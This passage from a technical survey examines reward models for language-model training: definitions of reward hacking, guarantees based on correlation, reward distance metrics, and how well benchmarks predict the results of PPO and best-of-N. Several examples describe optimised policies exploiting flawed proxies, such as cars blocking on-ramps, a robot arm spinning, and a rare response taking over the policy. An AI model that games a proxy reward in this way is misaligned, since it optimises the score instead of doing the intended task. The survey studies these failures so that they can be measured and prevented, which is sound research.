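To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal for 16,000 responses from Llama 2 but were harder to classify for random strings of tokens. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but a policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in proxy reward for a divergence of 13.35. They concluded that both models are probably light-tailed, though their search covered only a tiny share of the possible strings. Heavy tails therefore probably do not explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to dependence between error and quality.

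### Two definitions of reward hacking

Researchers often call failures like these reward hacking, but they define the term differently. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

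Almost no useful proxy passes this test. Skalse and colleagues proved that on the set of all policies, two unhackable reward functions must rank every policy identically, unless one of them gives all policies the same return. This is because policies can randomise and returns are averages. In the example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. A coarser proxy that scores A as 1 and both B and C as 0 never reverses the order of two individual responses, but it can reverse the order of two policies. Suppose one policy always answers B, and another answers A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time. The second policy has a lower true return than the first (−0.2 against 0) but a higher proxy return (0.4 against 0).

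The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose the true and proxy rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. One policy is then best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. For any third policy, some mixture of these two has the same true return, and some mixture has the same proxy return. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the third policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which would make the pair hackable. So the two mixtures must be the same for each third policy, and both rewards rank all policies the same way.

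Considering only good policies does not help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose proxy return is close to the maximum. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this finite-set theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each situation) not all lie on a straight line. If they do, every non-constant reward ranks the policies in one order or its reverse. A language model's response probabilities can vary continuously, so the negative result is the relevant one for language models.

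Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict, because it counts a reversal no matter how small the loss is or how unlikely training is to encounter the two policies. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a weaker definition that depends on a reference policy. A reward function is a proxy if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the reference policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

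In one example, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic, and the proxy reward is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds correlate with shorter journeys. The optimised cars block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps never arrive.

In the four-response example, ρ is 0.95. Under this definition, optimising at β = 0.5 is reward hacking, but optimising at β = 2 is not, because the true return rises. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the two rewards are hackable whatever the value of β.

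### What correlation guarantees

The weaker definition comes with a guarantee. Write Δr for the change in proxy return from the reference policy to π, and ΔJ for the change in true return, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

ΔJ ≥ (1/ρ) · [Δr − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)],

where χ² is the divergence of the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. To derive it, split the standardised proxy into ρ times the standardised true reward and a remainder, which has variance 1 − ρ² and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a shift from the reference policy to π cannot raise the average of the remainder by more than √((1 − ρ²) · χ²). Whatever is left of the gain in proxy return must come from the true reward.

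For the optimised policy in the example, χ² is 951. In the original units, the theorem limits the fall in true return to 2.26, and the actual fall is 2.23. Even with a correlation of 0.95, true return can therefore fall sharply if the policy moves far enough.

The theorem gives a reason to penalise √χ² instead of the KL divergence. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of π/π_ref, while χ² grows with the ratio, so it penalises a policy much more for giving responses that are rare under π_ref. With the theorem's coefficient, the best policy in the example answers A 97% of the time and D 3% of the time, for a true return of 0.92. With the KL penalty, the true return is at most 0.54 for any β. However, choosing the coefficient for √χ² requires knowing ρ, which in turn requires knowing the true reward.

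The advantage was much smaller when Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model and used a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and optimising without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty gave 16.94, a difference within the variation between runs.

What the penalty applied to mattered more in tasks with many steps. A simulated insulin controller hardly differed from the reference policy in any single decision but let glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty on single decisions failed to improve on the reference policy, while a penalty on the states the policy visited and the actions it took there closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. The two penalties are equivalent for single answers from a chatbot, but they may differ for agents that take many steps.

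Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculated the worst case exactly. Their policy maximises its return under the least favourable reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy. In the notation above, the lowest possible value of ΔJ is

ρ · Δr − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − Δr²).

Subtracting Δr² tightens the guarantee. The unknown part of the true reward is uncorrelated with the proxy, so a policy's movement in the direction of the proxy cannot lower that part. In the example, this formula limits the fall to 2.23, which matches the actual fall because the true reward is almost exactly the worst one the correlation allows.

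Liu and colleagues reported better worst-case returns than the earlier method in five environments, including one with a language model. They also tried an ensemble of reward models there, but it improved the true return only slightly. A variant of their method treats the true reward as a weighted sum of known features, so the worst-case weights show which features the policy is exploiting. The variant lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on features not included in the sum.

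Neither guarantee covers behaviour that the reference policy never shows. The correlation doesn't restrict the rewards for such behaviour, so the worst case is unlimited. Liu and colleagues left this behaviour out of their worst-case scores and reported its frequency separately. They also had to choose ρ by trying several values.

### Distances between reward functions

Another approach is to compare a learned reward directly with the true one, using a distance that predicts regret. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first such distance, EPIC. It removes differences that cannot affect the optimal policy, then calculates √((1 − correlation)/2) over a coverage distribution that the tester chooses. The result is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. For single responses to a prompt, the first step only removes a constant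 from each prompt's scores.

The choice of coverage distribution can change the conclusion. In the four-response example, EPIC is 0.16 if the tester uses the reference policy's probabilities. If the tester weights all four responses equally, the correlation becomes −0.58 and EPIC rises to 0.89.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret of the policy optimised for the learned reward is at most

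16K · ‖R‖₂ · EPIC/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is the largest factor by which either optimal policy (for the true or the learned reward) exceeds the coverage distribution on any step. K is 1,000 for the reference probabilities and 4 for equal weights. In both cases the limit is far above 3, the largest possible loss. EPIC also gives no lower limit on regret. In an environment where actions have no effect, regret is zero however much two rewards differ.

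*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) closed that gap by taking the environment into account. STARC metrics remove every difference that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in that environment, rescale both rewards to the same size and measure the distance between them. The worst-case regret, as a share of the range of true returns, then lies between two constant multiples of this distance. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and any other metric with this property must equal STARC distance up to constant factors. EPIC does not give even an upper bound on regret measured this way, because ‖R‖₂ can be large when the range of achievable returns is tiny.

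Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. A STARC metric correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. A different choice of norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

STARC avoids dependence on a test set by counting every possible transition, including those that the reference policy hardly ever makes. In the example, a version that weights the responses equally gives a distance of 1.78, on a scale where a reward and its opposite are 2 apart. In large environments, testers have to estimate the distance from random transitions, and the estimates can be poor. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues obtained about 0.9 for two rewards whose true distance is zero, although they still ranked the rewards they compared correctly. With language models, almost all random strings of tokens are gibberish, so a uniform sample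 would mostly measure whether two rewards agree about gibberish. A sample from the reference policy would miss responses like D.

The remaining method, which Gleave and colleagues wanted to avoid, is to train a policy on the learned reward and examine what it does. This takes a lot of compute, and a bad result may be due to the training algorithm rather than the reward model. A good result can also hide errors in the reward model. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks them A, C, B, the policy will correctly choose A. If A later becomes unavailable, the policy will choose C, even though the user prefers B.

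## How well do benchmark scores predict the policy that results?

Developers can rarely train a policy on every candidate reward model, so they usually choose one by its score on a fixed benchmark. These scores predict the results of best-of-N sampling fairly well. For reinforcement learning, they are mostly useful only for identifying very bad reward models. Among reasonable ones, the highest-scoring model often doesn't produce the best policy.

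### What the main benchmarks contain

*RewardBench* covers chat, reasoning and safety. It has 2,985 prompts, many of them from existing tests of language models (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*). Some prompts come with a pair of working and buggy code samples, and others with a refusal and an answer.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) objected in *RM-Bench* that benchmarks often take the chosen response from a strong language model and the rejected one from a weak model, so a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both responses in nearly all domains, though an uncensored model wrote the harmful ones. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts: 529 in mathematics, 441 in safety, 228 in coding and 129 in chat. For the chat prompts, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked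 both versions. The labels for coding and mathematics came from unit tests and reference answers.

In one item about Schrödinger's cat, the correct answer says the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48, the wrong answer 4.47, and a longer answer with the same error 4.66.

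Every RM-Bench response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the chosen response with each version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons. Three are "easy" because the chosen response has the richer style, three are "normal" because the styles match, and three are "hard" because the rejected response has the richer style. Skywork-Reward, a leading family of reward models at the time, reached 70.1% overall but only 46.6% on the hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing. A preference for length raises accuracy on the easy comparisons and lowers it on the hard ones, so the gap between them shows the bias better than the average does.

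*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unpublished messages from real chatbot users. They cover six domains: Focus (495 prompts), Factuality (475), Safety (450), Math (183), Precise Instruction Following (160) and Ties (102). The labelling method depends on the domain. For example, two language models had to agree on whether a response was factually accurate, while small programs checked whether a response had followed a precise instruction. One prompt is a request for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. Only one of its four responses follows the instruction. The same language model wrote all four, so a reward model cannot find the right one by recognising the output of a better model.

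Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to predict the results of training. One part contains 16,038 pairs of responses from 20 language models, with votes from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena. The other part, called Correctness, has 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks with checkable answers, and each prompt comes with 32 responses from a single language model. A typical prompt is a programming task, and unit tests determine which of the responses work. Testers can calculate the reward model's accuracy on pairs of correct and incorrect responses, or plot how often its highest-scoring response among K is correct as K rises from 1 to 32. On the coding tasks, many reward models showed overoptimisation as K grew.

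RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and PPE remain in use. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), for instance, reports results on all three.

### The same reward models under best-of-N and PPO

RewardBench 2 reports the largest comparison of benchmark scores with outcomes. It scored 113 reward models on the benchmark, then had each one pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Benchmark scores and test results had a Pearson correlation of 0.87, a measure of how closely points follow a straight line. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak open model. The correlation may be lower for stronger models, which answered so many questions correctly that the choice among their answers mattered less.

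The researchers also used PPO to train the same model against 17 reward models, with a KL coefficient of 0.05. They averaged each policy's scores over nine tests. The starting policy's average was 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu 3, trained on prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
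| Built on Tulu 3, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu 3, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the three reward models that the researchers had deliberately spoiled by reversing the labels. Among the nine matched reward models in the first row, a difference of nearly 19 points on the benchmark corresponded to a difference of only 1.2 points in the policy's score after PPO, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but PPO against them raised the policy's score by at most 2.3 points, compared with about 6 for the nine matched models.

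Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result is 0.72. Without the three spoiled models, it is −0.72. A few obviously broken reward models can therefore make a benchmark look like a good predictor of PPO results. For the remaining 14 models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and best-of-16 result is 0.65.

RewardBench 2 attributes the poor results in the second and third rows to a mismatch between reward model and policy. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 started from the same base model and differ only in later training, so a mismatch can occur even within one family. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the KL penalty. They also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, although this does not show how the mismatch harmed PPO. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model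 to their own model, instead of using the reward model itself.

Other benchmarks would not have revealed the mismatch. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct also had the three highest scores on RM-Bench, PPE Correctness and the original RewardBench. This is hard to reconcile with the strong correlation that Liu, Yao and colleagues report between RM-Bench scores and the performance of PPO policies.

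Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, had already found that large differences between reward models shrank under PPO. They trained Tulu 2 13B against four reward models, which had 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of datasets.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Best-of-N gain | School mathematics after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average of all tests after PPO |
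|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average score. That policy was still much better than the starting policy, which averaged 56.8, and the averages of the four trained policies span only 1.2 points. The ranking also depends on which outcome is measured. One 70B reward model produced the best policy for school mathematics, and the other produced the best policy on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests.

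### Human votes on the trained policies

Frick and colleagues used human votes to evaluate the trained policies. They selected nine reward models, mostly from the top of the RewardBench ranking. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response, and an answer at a random lower rank became the rejected one. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of the same Llama model on each of the nine datasets. They put the policies on Chatbot Arena for six days, where users cast 12,190 votes on them and on three unmodified models.

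The nine policies had Arena scores between 1172 and 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The size of the reward model did not predict the score, since one with 7 billion parameters led to a score of 1204 and one with 20 billion from the same developer led to 1173.

PPE scores had a correlation of up to 0.77 with the Arena scores, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor. The PPE correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that training exploits any domain in which a reward model is weak.

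These figures are uncertain. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of metric and prompt category on the same nine policies, which tends to inflate the best result. Chatbot Arena supplied both the test labels and the outcome, so sharing Arena users' taste in style raises both a reward model's test score and its policy's Arena score. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with the human-vote half fell slightly, while those with the Correctness half did not change. The negative result for RewardBench is also uncertain, because reward models chosen from the top of a ranking differ little in score.

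The design also made accuracy more useful than it would be under PPO, because the reward models scored only answers from the original model, not those the policies produced during training. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may lead to more overoptimisation and require different qualities in a reward model.

### Accuracy and regret in a controlled experiment

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, which avoided the many other differences found between reward models from different developers. Each model served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. The researchers measured each proxy's accuracy on RewardBench data and optimised Llama 3 8B Instruct against that proxy, by best-of-1,280 and by PPO without a KL penalty.

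The outcome was the share of the possible gain that the proxy delivered:

[J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π*) − J(π₀)].

Wen and colleagues optimise one policy for a proxy reward model and another, in the same way, for the gold reward model. They then divide the first policy's gain in average gold score over the starting policy by the second's. If the proxy's policy gains 1.5 points and the gold model's policy gains 2, the ratio is 0.75. They use this ratio as their measure of regret, although a higher value means a better policy. Its Spearman correlation with the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies.

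The earlier model of a proxy, a normally distributed gold score plus independent normal noise, shows what accuracy would predict. Let s be the gold score's share of the proxy's variance. For two random responses, the difference in gold score and the difference in proxy score have a correlation of √s. Two normal quantities with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where π is now the number 3.14. So

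accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π.

Under these assumptions, s is also the share of any gain in proxy reward that is a gain in gold reward. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a share of 0.10, 75% to 0.50 and 90% to 0.90. If all errors were of this kind, a developer would need to know only the accuracy. Wen and colleagues calculated the same curve numerically and found pairs of proxy and gold reward models that were far from it. With one gold reward model, the gold score hardly fell as N grew. With another, it fell for nearly all proxies, including some with similar accuracy. Independent noise cannot explain such a fall, either here or in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

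Wen and colleagues then varied the test set. Using answers from the policy's own starting model did not consistently improve the prediction, and the quality of the answers mattered more. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of best-of-N when the chosen responses were of middling quality and the rejected ones were poor. For PPO, it predicted best with excellent chosen responses and middling rejected ones, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high scores. Rewriting the test prompts weakened the prediction for PPO, and the more prompts they rewrote, the weaker it became.

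Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67, an increase within the variation between samples. A moderate KL penalty had a larger effect. In a separate set of PPO runs, the correlation was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.1.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores, but policy-gradient training depends on that size. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that if a reward model's scores vary little across a policy's responses, both the proxy reward and the true reward rise slowly. This can happen even when the reward model is perfectly accurate.

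Suppose a policy gives three responses with equal probability, and consider two reward models:

| Response | True reward | Flat scores | Spread-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The flat scores put all three pairs in the right order, for an accuracy of 100%. The spread-out scores reverse B and C, for an accuracy of 67%. If the policy has a separate parameter for each response, policy-gradient training changes that parameter in proportion to π(y) · [r(y) − average r]. The true return then rises at the rate

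Σ π(y)² · [r(y) − average r] · [R(y) − J].

This is 0.0011 for the flat scores and 0.058 for the spread-out scores, so the less accurate reward model initially improves the policy 52 times as fast. In best-of-N, the flat scores work better because only the order of the scores matters, and the flat scores never rank C above B.

Multiplying the flat scores by 50 would remove the problem here, and GRPO's rescaling of scores within each group has a similar effect. A single multiplier is not enough if the scores are flat for some prompts and spread out for others.

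Razin and colleagues also proved that different starting policies may need different reward models. For example, a reward model may separate excellent answers from poor ones but hardly distinguish between poor ones. Its scores vary widely for a policy that gives both kinds of answer, but hardly at all for a policy that gives only poor ones. A ranking of reward models that ignores the starting policy therefore cannot be right for both policies.

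Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, showed that some scoring errors speed up learning. In their example, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the policy starts out giving the mediocre response much more often than the best one, training on the true reward first moves almost all probability to the mediocre response and then stalls. Training on a proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1 moves probability directly to the best one. They proved that the time saved grows without limit as the best response's initial probability falls. A ranking test would still count the score of −1 as an error.

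Shang and colleagues also proved that errors on sufficiently rare responses have almost no effect over a fixed period of training. The maximum probability the theorem allows for these misjudged responses shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. This is consistent with the earlier example in which D, given one time in a thousand, took over the policy, because that example described the policy at the end of optimisation.

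Their proposed metric, harm-aware accuracy, does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average proxy reward, because training is unlikely to make such responses more common. To test it, they trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families against 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward.

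Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Noisy labels cannot explain the weak correlations, because ArmoRM both labelled the test pairs and measured the outcome. Unfamiliar prompts cannot explain them either, because the test prompts came from the training set. Shang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they calculated accuracy on RewardBench 2 and when they had a GPT model judge the policies.

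### Newer benchmarks

Several benchmarks from 2026 compare their own scores with policy outcomes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports Spearman correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N performance and 0.37 with PPO performance. For two earlier personalised benchmarks, the correlations were at most 0.09 and 0.14, respectively. All these correlations are multiples of 1/35 after rounding, which suggests that they come from ranking only six reward models, too few to distinguish 0.37 from zero.

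*PRMB* (2026) covers long counselling conversations and measures how closely the response picked by best-of-N resembles a counsellor's. PRMB scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with this resemblance, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2 scores. The small difference is weak evidence that a specialised benchmark predicts better, and resemblance to one counsellor's wording is a narrow measure of quality.

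*R-Align* (2026) examines generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts was only weakly related to the quality of the policies trained with these models. On one dataset, a score that also depends on whether the reasons are sound correlated with policy quality at 0.947. Checking the verdict alone would not reveal, for example, that a reward model picked the right response because of its length.

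*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) compares any two reward models on the pairs of responses, chosen from a large pool, on which their scores disagree most. This makes better use of a limited number of labels, because pairs that both models order the same way cannot show which model is better. The method cannot reveal an error that both models share.

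### Why the studies disagree

The optimiser explains part of the disagreement. In both Wen and colleagues' experiment and the RewardBench 2 comparison, accuracy predicted the results of best-of-N better than those of PPO. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores and stays close to the starting policy. Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment resembles best-of-N because the reward models only ranked a fixed set of answers from the original model.

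The choice of reward models probably matters as much. Wen and colleagues used reward models that differed mainly in how noisy their training labels were, so a single number could describe their quality. Shang and colleagues used reward models from different developers and found much weaker correlations. Wen and colleagues saw a hint of the same effect in an additional best-of-N experiment, where accuracy predicted results much less well for reward models trained on different amounts of data than for reward models of different sizes.

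The relationship between reward model and policy clearly mattered in the RewardBench 2 experiment, but only three of its 17 reward models came from a different starting model than the policy. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, the ranking of the four policies depended on the outcome measure. The choice of measure seems less important for the weak correlations that Shang and colleagues found, which persisted with a different judge.

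None of these studies varied all four factors separately, so the relative importance of the factors is unknown. For a developer who plans to use PPO, the evidence supports using a benchmark to reject poor reward models and then comparing the rest in short training runs on the actual policy.

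## When is a feature spurious, and how can that be tested?

To predict what a policy will exploit, developers need to know how strongly a reward model's score depends on a feature of the responses and whether the true reward also depends on it. Developers can measure the score's dependence by experimenting on the reward model. It is harder to establish whether the true reward depends on the feature, because that depends on what people want, and their comparisons of responses do not fully determine the answer.

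### The conditional definition

Lamparth and colleagues start from a list of measurable features φ₁ to φ_K, such as length, expressed confidence and sycophancy. Feature φᵢ is spurious if the expected true reward on the audit distribution,

E[R | prompt, φ₁, …, φ_K],

does not vary with φᵢ when the prompt and the other listed features stay fixed. Otherwise the feature is structurally relevant.

The result depends on both the list and the data. Suppose that the true reward is the number of correct points in an answer, that each point takes 40 words, and that the remaining words are padding. In each of two data sets, four kinds of answer to the same prompt are equally common:

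| Correct points (true reward) | Length in data set A | Length in data set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 or 100 words | 140 or 180 words |
| 3 | 140 or 180 words | 140 or 180 words |

In data set A, all writers pad equally, while in data set B, writers who know less pad more. The correlation between length and the true reward is 0.89 in A and zero in B. If length is the only listed feature, it is structurally relevant in A and spurious in B. If the list also includes the number of correct points, length is spurious in both, because an answer with one correct point has a true reward of 1 whatever its length.

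Real data sets differ in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis of the rule "prefer neutrality to information". On the pairs where it applied, the rule matched 58.0% of the human labels in PRISM, a data set of conversations with 21 language models, but only 40.8% in data from Chatbot Arena.

The definition works only if the features can vary separately. Suppose the data contains only 200-word answers with bullet points and 100-word answers without them. Fixing the format then fixes the length, so the expected reward cannot vary with length, and length counts as spurious. Formatting counts as spurious by the same argument, even if the true reward depends on one of the two. Lamparth and colleagues rule this out by assuming that almost every response has a possible counterpart that differs in φᵢ alone. They admit that this assumption is fragile for natural language. For example,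 a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks.

### The causal reading

On the causal reading, a feature is spurious if it has no direct effect on the true reward, meaning that any effect it has passes through other listed features. In the example, the number of correct points affects both length and the true reward, but length does not affect the true reward. Length is therefore causally spurious in both data sets, whatever other features are listed.

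The causal and conditional readings agree under three assumptions:

- The data contain enough variety for each feature to change while the others stay fixed.
- No unlisted factor affects both the features and the true reward. Data set A violates this if length is the only listed feature, because the number of correct points affects both.
- Effects do not cancel exactly, a condition known as faithfulness. Suppose extra length improves narrative answers and harms step-by-step answers by the same amount, and the list does not distinguish the two. The expected reward may then stay constant as length changes, although length matters for every answer.

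Lamparth and colleagues treat the causal notion as the basic one and the conditional definition as the part of it that data can reveal.

### Why preference data cannot settle the question

Many features are partly informative, and length is the standard example. A longer answer may be more complete, which readers value directly, but length also varies with hedging, flattery and the padding that language models add when they are unsure. Because the definition classifies whole features, it counts length as structurally relevant if any direct benefit remains, even when most of the extra words are padding. To separate useful length from padding, researchers need experiments, trusted labels or assumptions about what stays constant across data sets.

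Preference data alone are not enough to tell whether a feature is spurious, because different rewards can fit the same comparisons. Suppose every labelled pair consists of an answer that makes three correct points in 180 words and an answer that makes one correct point in 60 words. One candidate reward counts the correct points, and another divides the number of words by 60. Both rewards differ by 2 between the answers, so under the Bradley–Terry formula both predict that labellers will choose the longer answer 88% of the time. Collecting more comparisons of this kind would not distinguish the two rewards.

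A different comparison would separate the two rewards. If labellers compare a one-point answer padded to 180 words with a three-point answer of 140 words, the reward that counts points predicts that they will choose the padded answer 12% of the time, and the one that counts words predicts 66%. But if labellers prefer the padded answer, their choices won't show why, because the labels would be the same whether they value length or read carelessly.

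### Misidentified rewards in robot tasks

Tien, He and colleagues were the first to systematically study this problem in learning from preferences, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They used three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They labelled pairs of robot movements using each task's known true reward, so the labels contained no human error. They then fitted a reward model to about 52,000 comparisons and trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

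| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the much better policy trained on the true reward, so the training algorithm did not cause the failure.

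In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement. The reward model also received joint angles and joint speeds, which are nuisance features because they have no effect on the true reward. It learned to reward the speed of one joint, and the policy folded the arm and spun it. On the test data, the reward model had correctly ranked folded arms below arms that reached the target, yet it gave a much higher score to an arm that folded and then spun. Removing the nuisance features greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in.

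The feeding robot, by contrast, failed because its reward model used a relevant feature in the wrong way. In nearly all the training data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the signed distance between spoon and mouth equals the ordinary distance. Behind the mouth, the signed distance is negative. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance, so it scored a spoon behind the person's head above one at the mouth. No list of spurious features would include the spoon's position, because it does matter to the true reward.

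### Artefacts that reward models memorise

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, July 2026) finds that reward models memorise artefacts of their data sets, which are patterns that result from how researchers assembled the data. To score memorisation of a labelled pair, the paper takes the average probability that reward models trained on the pair give to the labeller's choice, and subtracts the average for models not trained on it. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.4, the memorisation score is 0.5.

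Verhoeven and colleagues estimated the scores by training reward models built on Llama 3.2 1B on 25 subsets of PRISM and 25 subsets of a second data set, Community. Each pair appeared in 20 of its data set's 25 subsets. They then tested which features of the responses and the users predicted the scores.

In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors was which language model had written each response. The reward models had learned to favour the style of certain language models. They did much worse on unseen pairs in which a favoured model's response had lost, and they memorised such pairs when they appeared in training. This shortcut was unavailable in Community, where the same language model wrote all the responses to a prompt. The reward models there did worse on unseen pairs from less educated users, nearly all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave. These users did not differ from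 the others in English proficiency or choice of topics, so Verhoeven and colleagues describe the effect as memorisation of the recruitment wave.

Similarly, the reward models gave higher scores to longer responses in unseen pairs and memorised the exceptions, such as pairs in which the labeller had chosen a one-word answer. They also memorised pairs with a large gap in human preference, although these should be the easiest to judge from general rules. Widening the score gap on such pairs reliably lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, but it hardly improved predictions for unseen pairs.

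The favoured language models were often the ones people also preferred, so a model's identity is partly informative within PRISM. That identity is useless when a reward model has to rank several responses from the same policy. A random test split of PRISM would not reveal this, because it contains the same 21 language models. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore recommend holding out whole groups of users or all the responses from certain language models.

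These results are associations, and they are quite noisy because each pair has only five held-out estimates. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community. A smaller experiment with a larger reward model led to the same conclusions.

### Regression within and across prompts

The simplest test of a reward model is to regress its scores on the listed features. The resulting weights measure its reliance on each feature:

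g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ · E[Φ · r],

where Φ is the column of feature values, r is the score and the averages run over the audit distribution. These are the weights for which the weighted sum of features comes closest to the score in mean squared error.

Reliance on a feature also depends on the data and on the list of features in the regression. For example, a reward model might count correct points and ignore length. On data set A, a regression with length as the only feature (and a constant term) gives a weight of 0.02 per word, as if 100 extra words were worth two correct points. When the number of correct points is added to the list, the weight of length drops to zero.

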